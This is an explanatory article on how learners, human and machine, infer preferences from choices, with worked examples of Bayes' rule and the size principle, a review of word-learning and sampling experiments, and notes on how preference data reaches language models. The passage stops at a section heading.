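# Which explanation of a user's choices a model learns: the size principle and prior probability

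## How a learner chooses among explanations that all fit

Preference learning is inferring what people value from their choices. Online shops do it with purchases, and companies that build language models do it with large collections of choices between possible answers. They use the inferred values to predict future choices, so a mistake about the reason for one choice leads to a wrong prediction about another.

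Such mistakes are easy to make because a choice rarely has only one possible reason. Someone who chooses cream cheese over Brie may prefer affordable things in general, American things in general, or both, or may have no preference beyond cheese. This example comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale, where options can differ in thousands of features at once and the choice does not show which of them mattered. In its example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes and liberal arts, not to its coming first alphabetically, although both explanations fit.

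Explanations that fit the same choices can differ in how plausible they were from the start and in how strongly they predicted those choices. Bayes' rule combines the two. The size principle, which grew out of 1990s research on how people learn from a few examples, concerns the second: among the explanations that fit, a learner should lean towards the one that allows the fewest possibilities.

### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

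An *explanation* is a possible account of what the shopper values, specific enough to determine whether the shopper would accept each product. Statisticians and psychologists call it a *hypothesis*, which is why the formulas use the letter h. The products an explanation allows are its *extension*, and the number of them is its *size*, written |h|. If 40 of a shop's 100 products are cheap, the explanation "buys what is cheap" has size 40.

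Size is easy to confuse with *scope*, the range of situations in which an explanation is supposed to apply. An explanation with a narrower scope can have a larger extension. Suppose the shop stocks 100 products, 40 of them cheap, and 6 of its 12 cheeses are among the cheap ones. A shopper who is thrifty only about cheese accepts the 6 cheap cheeses and all 88 other products, 94 in total, while a shopper who is thrifty about everything accepts only the 40 cheap products.

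The *prior*, P(h), is the probability of an explanation before any choices come in. The *likelihood*, P(X | h), is the probability of the observed choices X if the explanation is true. The *posterior*, P(h | X), is the probability of the explanation in light of the choices, and Bayes' rule gives it:

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The numerator multiplies how well the explanation predicted the choices by how plausible it was beforehand. The denominator adds up the same product over every explanation on the list, which makes the posteriors sum to 1. Since the denominator is the same for all of them, it drops out of any comparison between two:

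$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid X)}{P(h_2 \mid X)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(X \mid h_1)}{P(X \mid h_2)}$$

The alphabet explanation for the student's choice shows why the prior is necessary. "Prefers whichever university comes first in the alphabet" predicts Brown over Penn State perfectly, so it has the highest possible likelihood, and only its tiny prior keeps it from being a serious candidate. Bayes' rule also compares only the explanations in the list. An explanation that nobody wrote down in effect has a prior of zero, and no number of purchases will raise its probability.

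### Where the size principle comes from

The likelihood depends on how the choices came about. Suppose the shopper takes a product at random from all the products that satisfy the shopper's values, each with the same chance. If the true explanation allows |h| products, then each of them has a probability of 1/|h|, and every product outside the set has a probability of 0. If the shopper makes n purchases in this way, each independent of the others, the probabilities multiply:

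$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^{n} & \text{if all } n \text{ purchases lie in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The size principle favors the explanation that allows the fewest products, among those that fit the user's purchases. Tenenbaum derives it in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, a paper on how people learn a concept from a few positive examples. Each explanation spreads a total probability of 1 over the products it allows, so one that allows fewer products gives each of them a higher probability. If the purchases all fall within the smaller set, the smaller explanation has therefore predicted them better.

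When two explanations both fit n purchases, their likelihood ratio is the ratio of their sizes raised to the power n. If one allows twice as many products as the other, the smaller one is favored 2 to 1 after one purchase and 1,024 to 1 after ten. The larger explanation also fits every purchase, but it has a lower likelihood because it assigns some probability to additional products that the user does not buy.

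*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Austin, Dallas and Houston. All three are cities in the United States, but someone drawing at random from American cities would be unlikely to pick three in a row from Texas. Psychologists call this a *suspicious coincidence*, and it counts against the larger explanation because "cities in Texas" accounts for the same three cities without one.

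For a quantity such as price, the size of an explanation is the length of the range it allows. If three purchases cost 2, 3 and 4 dollars, "pays between 2 and 4 dollars" spans 2 dollars and "pays between 1 and 5" spans 4, so the size principle makes the purchases 2 cubed, or 8, times as likely under the tighter range. If the three prices instead run from 2 to 10 dollars, they are only 1.25 cubed, or about 2, times as likely under "between 2 and 10" as under "between 1 and 11". Adding a dollar at each end therefore lowers the likelihood much more when the prices are close together. Tenenbaum's example has two such dimensions, healthy levels of insulin and of cholesterol, so an explanation is a rectangle and its size is an area.

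### Strong and weak sampling

All of this requires that the shopper draws from the acceptable products, an assumption called *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, something unrelated to the shopper's values picks the product, and the shopper only says yes or no to it.

A market researcher might pull items off the shelves at random and ask a shopper, "Would you buy this?" The researcher has a 1 in 100 chance of picking any given cheese, whatever the shopper values. Once the cheese is picked, a yes is certain under every explanation that allows it. The likelihood of the question and a yes together is therefore 1/100 under every explanation that fits, large or small, and 0 under every other explanation. The 1/100 cancels in Bayes' rule because it appears in the numerator and in every nonzero term of the denominator. The size of an explanation, |h|, therefore has no effect, and the explanations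 that fit all the answers keep their relative priors however many times the shopper says yes.

Tenenbaum calls a learner of this second kind "weak Bayes" and considers it the natural model when the learner, or a random process, chooses the objects and a teacher labels them. Its weakness is that it can't use acceptances alone to narrow down the explanations that fit them, so it needs refusals. If the shopper turns down an expensive American cheddar, the explanation "American" has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out. Refusals count the same under strong sampling, where a learner can combine them with purchases by the same rule, so the two assumptions differ only in how much evidence an acceptance provides.

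A preference for small sets can also arise without random sampling. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) recounts an argument for this by Navarro and Perfors. If a learner looks for features shared by objects that closely resemble one another, the weight each feature receives ends up inversely related to the number of objects that have it. However, this argument concerns how similar two objects seem. The exponent n, which turns a mild preference for small sets into an overwhelming one, still comes from repeated independent draws from the true set.

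### The number game

The standard illustration of the principle is a guessing game. In Tenenbaum's version, from *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest according to a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, then judges which other numbers it would accept. Strong sampling is one of the rules of the game, and the player knows this.

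Padmanabhan and colleagues take the numbers 2, 16 and 4, which are all even and all powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only 7 powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so each number that fits both explanations favors "powers of two" by a factor of 50/7, or about 7.1. The combined factor is about 51 after two numbers and (50/7) cubed, or about 364, after all three. To still prefer "even numbers", a player would have to have thought it more than about 364 times as plausible at the outset.

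"Between 2 and 16" is a closer rival to "powers of two" than "even numbers" is. It also fits and allows just 15 numbers, so "powers of two" is ahead by only about 10 to 1, and the prior matters a good deal. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 explanations: 5,050 intervals of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties. In the predictions he reports, he gives each group half of the prior probability, so an average mathematical property starts with about 150 times the prior of an average interval. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the same game, also combines priors over rules and intervals with the size-based likelihood.

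The prior also keeps the size principle from favoring explanations that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 8 and 32" fits 2, 16 and 4 as well, and it allows 5 numbers where "powers of two" allows 7, so size alone favors it by almost 3 to 1. Size alone favors "exactly 2, 4 and 16" by almost 13 to 1. For any set of examples, the smallest explanation that fits allows only those examples, so a learner with no priors would always choose it. People readily reject such explanations because they find them absurd even before seeing the examples.

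### A shop with a hundred products

The shopper's case works the same way, but includes priors. The shop sells 100 products, of which 40 are cheap, 25 are American, and 10 are both. Four of those 10 are cheeses, and the shopper buys one of the four on each visit, possibly the same one more than once. Every purchase fits all four explanations in the table below. The priors are based on the assumptions that thrift is a common motive, buying American is a less common one, and caring only about four particular cheeses is rare.

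After one purchase, the learner divides each prior by the size of the explanation. That gives 0.60/40 = 0.0150 for "cheap", 0.30/25 = 0.0120 for "American", 0.09/10 = 0.0090 for "cheap and American" and 0.01/4 = 0.0025 for "only these four cheeses". Dividing each number by their total, 0.0385, gives the posteriors. After each later purchase, the learner divides by the size again and rescales.

| Explanation | Size | Prior | After 1 purchase | After 2 | After 3 | After any number, weak sampling |
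|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 40 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| American | 25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Cheap and American | 10 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Only these four cheeses | 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

"Cheap" is the most probable explanation after one purchase, "cheap and American" after two, and "only these four cheeses" after three, although this last explanation had a prior probability of one in a hundred. Three purchases can raise its probability to 0.57 because a shopper choosing at random from all 40 cheap products would pick from those four cheeses three times in a row only once in a thousand tries. Anyone who finds 0.57 too high probably doubts that the shopper chose at random from all 40 more than they doubt the arithmetic. The shopper may have come in for cheese and never considered the other 36 products.

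In the last column, the market researcher supplies the products and the shopper says yes to each. The posteriors stay equal to the priors no matter how many times the shopper says yes, but one refusal changes them. If the shopper declines the expensive American cheddar, the probability of "American" drops to zero and the other probabilities increase in proportion, so "cheap" rises from 0.60 to 0.86, while "only these four cheeses" stays at about 0.01.

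### How many examples it takes to overturn a prior

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the point at which a small explanation catches up with a larger one that began as the favourite. Call them S and L. The prior odds favour L by P(L)/P(S), and each fitting example multiplies the odds in favour of S by |L|/|S|. Setting the two effects equal and taking logarithms gives the crossover:

$$n = \frac{\ln\big(P(L)/P(S)\big)}{\ln\big(|L|/|S|\big)}$$

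"Cheap" begins 6.7 times as probable as "cheap and American" but is 4 times as large, so the two are equally probable at n = ln 6.7 / ln 4, or about 1.4 purchases, and "cheap and American" becomes the most probable explanation at the second purchase. "Cheap and American" begins 9 times as probable as "only these four cheeses" but is 2.5 times as large, so those two are equally probable at n = 2.4, and "only these four cheeses" becomes the most probable at the third.

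The number of purchases needed to overcome a prior grows with the logarithm of the prior ratio, so even a very strong prior delays the crossover by a limited amount. Suppose the prior of the four-cheese explanation were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, with the prior of "cheap and American" unchanged. Although the four-cheese explanation would start out ten thousand times less plausible, the crossover would move only ten purchases later, from the third to the thirteenth.

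A size ratio close to 1 has a much larger effect on how many examples are needed. Each example raises the odds of "powers of two except 8 and 32" over "powers of two" by a factor of only 7/5. If a player initially thinks the version with exceptions is a thousand times less plausible, it takes 21 examples to become the more probable explanation. By then the player would have good reason to consider it, since 21 random draws from the seven powers of two would miss both 8 and 32 less than once in a thousand tries.

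The formula assumes strong sampling and that every example fits both explanations. A single purchase of cheap imported pasta would rule out "cheap and American", no matter how many examples had fit it before. Under weak sampling, each fitting example multiplies the odds by 1, so there is no crossover.

### Averaging over explanations or picking one

A posterior is the probability of one explanation, and a learner can use the posteriors to predict the next choice in more than one way. The Bayesian way is to average over the explanations, so the probability that the shopper would accept a new product y is the sum of the posteriors of all the explanations that allow it.

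$$P(y \text{ acceptable} \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X)$$

The learner generalises less after seeing more purchases of the same kind. Three of the four explanations, all but "only these four cheeses", allow a tin of cheap American beans. Their posterior probabilities add up to 0.94 after one purchase of cheese and 0.43 after three. Only "cheap" allows the cheap imported pasta, and its probability falls from 0.39 to 0.03.

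A learner can also pick one explanation and act as if it were certain. If it picks the most probable one, it settles on "cheap" after the first purchase and expects the shopper to accept the pasta, although the averaging learner gives that a less than even chance. After the third purchase it switches to the four cheeses and rules out the beans, which the averaging learner still gives a nearly even chance. Tenenbaum also considers an old method he labels MIN, which always picks the smallest explanation that fits. MIN would settle on the four cheeses after a single purchase, when that explanation has a posterior probability of 0.06. It uses the size principle but ignores the prior and does not average, and it matched people's judgments in the number game far less closely than the full model did.

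The choice between averaging over explanations and picking one matters more when the posterior is more spread out. When one explanation holds nearly all the probability, both methods give the same answers, and the learner seems to follow a rule. This happens quickly when the smallest explanation that fits is much smaller than the next, as with powers of two and even numbers. When many explanations of similar size remain plausible, as with overlapping price ranges, the averaging learner's predicted probabilities fall gradually with distance from the examples, so no single explanation describes what it has learned.

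### How a language model meets preference data

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A user's choices can reach the model in several forms.

The simplest case is a list of examples in the prompt, the text the user gives the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues do this with the number game. They tell the model that a program has produced 64 and 96, and ask whether the program will also produce 49. The model has to infer the pattern while answering, without any change to its weights, so researchers call this *in-context learning*.

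*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model and changes its weights. In its basic form, it uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The model learns to predict those answers with the same objective as in its original training on general text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Li and colleagues' cheese data are demonstrations in the form of chat transcripts in which the assistant expresses particular likes and dislikes.

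Comparisons contain a rejected option as well. A person, or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers commonly use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the first step is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

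$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The method raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference copy of the language model. Lambert stresses that the method still contains an implicit reward model, since the change in an answer's probability serves as its reward score.

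A Bradley-Terry score still has to come from features of the answers, and a comparison does not show which feature led to the higher score, just as a purchase does not show why the shopper made it. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that the standard model treats all the differences between two options as equally plausible reasons for the choice. For the student who chose Brown, the model would initially treat alphabetical order and class size as equally plausible reasons.

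## How people infer rules and preferences from a few examples

Players of the number game know that the examples are random, and they can count how many numbers each rule allows. Someone working out what a word means, or what a friend likes, usually isn't told how the examples came about, and the candidate explanations have no obvious size. Most of the evidence on what people do in these cases comes from word-learning experiments. The problem resembles the shopper's, since a new word applied to one Dalmatian could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal.

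### One Dalmatian or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed 22 students one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After a single example, such as one Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the pictures from the same narrow category (more Dalmatians), 76% of those from the same everyday category (dogs of other breeds) and 9% of those from the same broad category (other animals). After three Dalmatians, they still chose 95% of the Dalmatians but only 16% of the other dogs.

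The two extra pictures also fit "dog", so a learner who only rules out meanings that don't fit would have treated one Dalmatian and three alike. But the size principle predicts the drop from 76% to 16%, which psychologists call the suspicious-coincidence effect. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, the students chose 91% of the other dogs, up from 76% after a single Dalmatian. They had evidently given the narrow meaning some probability after one Dalmatian, and the other breeds ruled it out.

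Xu and Tenenbaum then repeated the experiment with 36 children aged three and four, using toys. The share of other everyday-category members that the children picked fell from 31% after one example to 13% after three, but the results were noisy, partly because many children picked only a few toys. In a third experiment, with another 36 children, the experimenter held up ten toys one by one and asked whether each was a fep.

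The third experiment also tested whether children respond differently to three toys than to one because they hear the word more often. Each toy is normally named once, so a learner who merely counts how often a word accompanies a kind of object would get three times as much practice from three toys. To equalize the repetitions, the experimenter named the single toy three times and each of the three toys once. The children accepted 40% of the other members of the everyday category after one toy and 6% after three, so repeating the word could not account for the difference.

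Adults and children differed most after one example, when the prior matters most. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that names tend to apply at the level of "dog", which psychologists call the basic level, and that young children have not yet learned this. Two more examples were enough to overcome the adults' preference for the basic level.

### Showing the examples one at a time

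Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that people generalised narrowly in these experiments because they saw all the examples at once. On their account, someone who sees three Dalmatians side by side can compare them, and so notices and remembers the details they share. Someone who sees only one has nothing to compare it with, so they remember it less specifically and accept a wider range of dogs. This explanation doesn't require people to reason about how the examples were sampled.

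If comparison causes the effect, it should disappear when people see the pictures one at a time. Spencer and colleagues first reproduced the effect with 19 adults and pictures shown together. They then showed 20 adults the three pictures one at a time, for a second each, and the effect reversed: people chose more of the other dogs after three examples than after one. In a last experiment they showed six examples, which should make a Bayesian learner generalise even more narrowly, but people still generalised broadly.

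*Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) pointed out that the experiments also differed in the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's students had seen the single examples first, while the people who saw the pictures one at a time had started with the groups of three. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 people in each, varying the order, the timing and two smaller details. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals. A d of 0.5 counts as medium.

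When the single examples came first, the effect size d was between 1.1 and 1.43, whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. When the groups of three came first, d was close to zero for pictures shown together and between −0.18 and −0.43 for pictures shown one at a time. Across all the experiments, including the earlier ones, order predicted the size of the effect, but timing alone did not.

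Their explanation is compatible with the size principle. A person who has already seen three green peppers may take the next one as a fourth example of the same thing, although the experimenter counts it as the only example. The earlier results in the table fit this account. Even when the pictures were shown together, people chose far fewer other members of the everyday category after a single example if they had seen the groups of three first.

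| Experiment | Pictures | When single examples came | Everyday-category choices after one | After several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | Together | First | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children asked yes or no | Together | Separate group of children | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, replication | Together | Before or after the threes | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary | Together | After the threes | 25% | 17% |
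| Spencer and colleagues, supplementary | Together | After the threes | 16% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three examples | In turn | After the threes | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six examples | In turn | After the sixes | 40% | 52% |

The fourth-example account does not easily explain two results. If people were counting examples, they should have taken a new name for the later pepper as a sign that it belonged to a new category, but changing the name made no difference. Lewis and Frank reply that people may have paid little attention to the names, which they were not tested on. The account also does not explain why people who began with three pictures generalised more broadly when they saw the pictures one at a time. Lewis and Frank can only guess that the sequence made the task feel harder and people fell back on the everyday category.

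Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the existing data and found that the number of examples and their timing each affect how broadly people generalise. He argues that earlier work obscured this by focusing on whether the two interact. In his model, the learner builds one provisional meaning from the features of the objects it has seen, rather than comparing a list of meanings, and revises that meaning if later objects fit it badly. Caplan tested the model against people's choices in seven experimental conditions and found that it accounts for both effects.

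People can behave as the size principle predicts without calculating anything like 1/|h|. Whether they calculate it matters most when the order or timing of the examples varies. A Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent draws and remembers them all reaches the same posterior in any order, but a learner that revises a single guess may not reach the same conclusion.

### Who picked the examples

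The size principle depends on strong sampling, so people should generalise less narrowly when the examples were chosen independently of the true set. The two researchers who ran the Dalmatian experiments tested this in a separate study. Everyone ended up with three named objects from the same narrow category. For some people, a teacher who knew the word had picked all three. The others saw one named object, guessed two more with the same name, and heard that both guesses were right.

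A learner's guess is close to weak sampling, because the learner doesn't know the meaning and so can't draw from the true set. Both adults and children generalised more broadly from their own guesses than from the teacher's examples. However, the study had only 14 adults, and the estimated effect, though very large (d = 1.49), had a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 2.97.

Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the experiment five times, recruiting 1,185 people and analysing the answers of 803. Most of the others were excluded because they gave inconsistent answers or guessed objects outside the narrow category, so their examples no longer matched the teacher's. The difference went in the expected direction all five times and was statistically reliable in the last two. Combined with the original results, the replications give an effect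 size (d) of 0.53, about a third of the original estimate for adults. Each person was counted as generalising either broadly or narrowly, so this effect means the odds of generalising broadly were roughly two and a half times as high after guessing.

The replications differed in several ways, including how much the objects varied and whether a picture of the teacher appeared. Lewis and Frank warn against attributing the different results to these details. Their last two experiments used the same procedure, but the results differed nearly as much as those of the first two, whose procedures differed in several respects.

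The experiment also can't show whether people assume strong sampling or make the stronger assumption that teachers choose examples to be helpful. A helpful teacher who meant "dog" would show different breeds, so three Dalmatians from such a teacher would be better evidence for "Dalmatian" than three random draws. Either assumption would make people generalise more narrowly from a teacher's examples than from their own guesses.

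### From words to preferences and moral rules

The same reasoning works when the examples are things somebody took. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) had preschoolers and 20-month-olds watch a person remove five toys of one kind from a container. The children inferred that the person preferred that kind only when the five toys did not reflect the mix in the container.

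The size principle gives the same answer. Suppose a fifth of the toys are ducks, and the container is large enough that removing a few toys hardly changes the mix. "Likes ducks" then allows a fifth as many toys as "takes anything", so five ducks in a row favour "likes ducks" by 5⁵ (3,125) to 1. If the container holds only ducks, the two explanations allow the same toys and the five picks favour neither. A child could also succeed without estimating any probabilities, by using a much cruder rule such as "people who keep taking the uncommon thing want it".

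In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) showed participants 47 choices, along with the options rejected in each, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each one suggested a preference for a particular item. The rankings agreed with a model that assumes people tend to choose the option they value most and infers their values from their choices.

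In such a model, the strength of the evidence depends on the options a person passed over. Someone with no preference would pick a given sweet half the time from two options and a fifth of the time from five, so picking it from five is stronger evidence of a preference. This effect depends on how many options were on offer, whereas the size principle depends on how many options an explanation would accept. The rankings are therefore good evidence that people reason from likelihoods, but not that they use the size principle in particular.

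Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) apply the size principle to moral rules. People draw finer moral distinctions than a utilitarian rule would, since such a rule considers only how much good or harm results. Nichols and colleagues propose that children could learn narrow moral rules from scant and ambiguous evidence, the same way they learn narrow word meanings. One prominent alternative explanation is that emotions produce these moral judgments, and another is that humans have an innate moral grammar.

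Suppose adults scold a child five times for breaking something and never for failing to stop a breakage. The scoldings fit both "don't break things" and "don't let things get broken". If half of all violations of the broader rule are failures to prevent a breakage, the five scoldings are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely under the narrower rule.

This argument shows that a child could learn the narrower rule without an innate bias towards it, but not that children do. It also depends on what leads adults to scold. Parents may be more likely to notice a child who breaks a vase than one who watches it fall. If so, they would scold mostly for breaking things even if they held the broader rule, and a child who allowed for this would learn less from the five scoldings.

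### Simple explanations and flexible ones

People often prefer the simpler of two explanations, a preference known as Ockham's razor. An explanation can be simple because it allows few outcomes, which affects its likelihood as a small extension does. It can also be simple because it involves few causes, which may make it seem more plausible before people see the evidence.

Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, studied the few-outcomes kind. They told 178 people about two equally common species of frog-like animal, velmos and zorgits, which inherit the number of red spots on their backs from their mothers. A quarter of velmos have two spots. Depending on their group, participants read that zorgits always have two spots, have anywhere from one to four, or have anywhere from one to a hundred, with every number equally likely. Participants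 then decided which species a mother and her two babies, all with two spots, belonged to.

Because the babies inherit their spots, the family counts as a single draw. The probability of that draw is 1/4 if the family are velmos. If they are zorgits, it is 1, 1/4 or 1/100, depending on the group. Across these groups, the average answer fell from 4.62 to 3.95 and then to 2.55, on a scale from 1 (strongly velmos) to 6 (strongly zorgits). The zorgit explanation fitted the family in every group but lost support as it allowed more other outcomes.

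The arithmetic in that experiment is easy to do in one's head. In a second experiment, exact calculation was impractical. In it, 180 other participants judged which of two Halloween pumpkins a group of children had taken sweets from. One parent always filled a pumpkin with the same mix. For some participants, the other parent let a computer choose at random how many of each sweet to put in, and with the right numbers this second pumpkin would match the children's sweets better than the first. People still penalised the more flexible explanation, although few mentioned flexibility when they explained their answers. The six-point scale shows which explanation they favoured but not the odds they would have accepted, so the experiments can't establish that the penalty was as large as Bayes' rule requires.

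Bonawitz et al. studied the number of causes in preschoolers' causal explanations. Children learned that a red chip made one part of a toy light up and spin, a green chip activated the other part, and a blue chip activated both. The experimenter then pretended to knock over a bag of chips by accident, both parts started, and the children said what they thought had fallen into the toy. Either one blue chip or a red and a green chip together would explain it. The bag always held one blue chip, but the number of red and green chips varied between groups. By the researchers' calculation, this made the two-chip explanation one to six times as likely as the one-chip explanation, depending on the group.

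When the two explanations were equally likely, more children named the blue chip alone than red and green. As the odds shifted towards red and green, more children named those two, but over 30% still chose the blue chip when the odds were six to one. The researchers' ratios are conservative because they counted a blue chip falling with another chip as a case of the simple explanation. If only a blue chip falling alone counts, their assumptions make red and green three times as likely in the "equal" group and eighteen times as likely in the six-to-one group.

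These ratios assume that one chip was as likely to fall out as two. A child who thought one chip was much more likely would also have favoured blue, even with no preference for simplicity. Bonawitz et al. point out that, across all groups, children named one chip about as often as two (33 and 30 times), which fits the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The same paper describes an experiment in which young children had to explain a character's stomach ache. At first they were more likely to blame food than stress. After seeing evidence that pointed to stress, they were more likely to blame stress. Even young children can therefore give up an explanation they favour for one they first found implausible.

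The two kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations of the same choices. In the shop with a hundred products, a preference for few causes favours "cheap", which involves one motive, while the size principle favours "cheap and American", which involves two motives but allows fewer products.

### How strongly size counts

People favour explanations that cover fewer things, but less strongly than a learner who counted every member of a category and treated every example as a random draw from the true set. The Dalmatian experiment gives a rough estimate of the difference if the students' average choices are treated as one person's probabilities. The odds that the word covered other dogs then went from about 3 to 1 in favour after one example to about 5 to 1 against after three, so each additional example cut the odds by a factor of about four. Dalmatians make up far less than a quarter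 of the world's dogs, so a learner who counted actual dogs would have narrowed the meaning much faster. The students may have judged size by how varied a category looks, or they may have given each example less weight than the formula does.

Peterson and Griffiths tested the principle without any word learning. In their model, the similarity of two objects is the sum of the weights of the features they share:

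$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\, f_{ik}\, f_{jk}$$

Here f is 1 if an object has feature k, such as "has wings", and 0 otherwise. If every feature is equally plausible beforehand, the size principle makes a feature's weight w proportional to 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of objects that have the feature. A plot of log w against log |h| should therefore be a straight line with a slope of −1.

They estimated the weights from people's similarity ratings in 37 sets of objects. Fifteen sets came from one large database of everyday concepts and 17 from assorted older studies. The other five were sets of photographs, whose features came from a neural network trained to recognise images. The correlation between log weight and log size averaged −0.43, −0.63 and −0.42 in these three groups, where an exact fit to the size principle would give −1. The correlation was negative in 36 of the 37 sets.

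The agreement in direction among the correlations is more convincing than their averages, especially for the older studies. Their set of fish has a correlation of −1.00, but only two features received any weight, and two points always lie on a straight line. The correlations also varied widely in strength between similar sets, such as two sets of fruit, and Peterson and Griffiths could not identify why.

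Part of the shortfall could come from what people believe about sampling. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, allow for beliefs between the two extremes. A learner may think that each example comes from the true set with probability θ (theta) and otherwise from the whole range of N possibilities, whatever the true set is. The likelihood of one fitting example is then a mixture:

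$$P(x \mid h) = \frac{\theta}{|h|} + \frac{1-\theta}{N}$$

Strong sampling corresponds to θ = 1 and weak sampling to θ = 0. In two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture of the two, but the proportions varied widely between people and with the structure of the information. Lewis and Frank say this variability makes the size and consistency of the original teacher effect surprising.

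In the shop, one purchase that fits both explanations favours "cheap and American" over "cheap" by 4 to 1 under strong sampling. The factor is 3.1 for a learner with θ = 0.5 and about 1.7 for one with θ = 0.1. After three such purchases, these factors multiply to 64, 31 and 4.5 respectively. The learner with θ = 0.1 would need nine purchases to become as confident as a learner that assumes strong sampling is after three.

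## When the size principle applies to preference data and when it does not

The quantity θ is a learner's belief about how examples arise. With preference data, this is often less uncertain, because the format shows who picked the options and what else the user could have taken. We can then write the probability of each example under each explanation and check whether it includes the explanation's size, |h|.

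### Lists of items the user picked

Playlists, wish lists and purchase histories are the preference data most like the number game. The user picks the items based on what they like, so Tenenbaum's likelihood of (1/|h|)^n applies, provided the user could have picked any item the explanation allows.

A shopper who only came in for cheese does not meet that condition. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, handle such cases with a function that equals 1 for observations that could have reached the learner and 0 for those that could not. The learner then treats the examples as random draws from the items that fit an explanation and could have been observed. At the cheese counter, "cheap" covers 6 items instead of the 40 it covers in the whole shop, and "cheap and American" covers 4 instead of 10. Each purchase therefore favours "cheap and American"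 by only 1.5 to 1, instead of 4 to 1.

After three purchases from the whole shop, "only these four cheeses" was the most probable explanation. At the counter, however, both it and "cheap and American" allow the same four cheeses, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of "cheap and American" however many the shopper buys.

### Choices from a menu

Many choices come with a known set of alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for a wide range of human feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off. If C is the set of options and r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability of choosing c is

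$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. Only options on the menu appear in the formula.

Jeon and colleagues do not discuss the size principle, but a local version of it follows from their formula. Suppose an explanation gives a value of 1 to every option it allows and 0 to the rest, and β is very large. If the explanation allows m of the options on the menu, each of those has a likelihood of 1/m.

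Suppose a menu has six products, of which four are American, two are cheap and one is both, and the user picks the one that is both. The likelihood of this choice is 1/4 under "American", 1/2 under "cheap" and 1 under "cheap and American", so it favours "cheap" over "American" by 2 to 1. The whole shop stocks 25 American products and 40 cheap ones, so the same choice from the whole shop would favour "American" over "cheap" by 1.6 to 1. Whoever writes the menu can therefore change which of these two explanations the choice favours, although the user's values stay the same.

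Choices are weaker evidence when people sometimes choose badly. With β = 2, the three likelihoods become 0.23, 0.39 and 0.60, so "cheap and American" leads "American" by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If every option on a menu satisfies an explanation, the choice provides no evidence for it, just as taking five ducks from a container of only ducks is no evidence that someone likes ducks.

People who read preference data by eye may overlook how many options each user had. In six experiments with 10,092 American adults, *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* found that participants consistently underestimated how much the number of options matters when they predicted how much someone liked their choice. The error shrank when participants considered several menu sizes at once. This may help explain why Jern and colleagues, whose participants ranked 47 choices against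 one another, found that the rankings closely matched a model built on the same formula. The rank correlation between the model and the average ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for electric shocks.

### When the learner has the wrong menu

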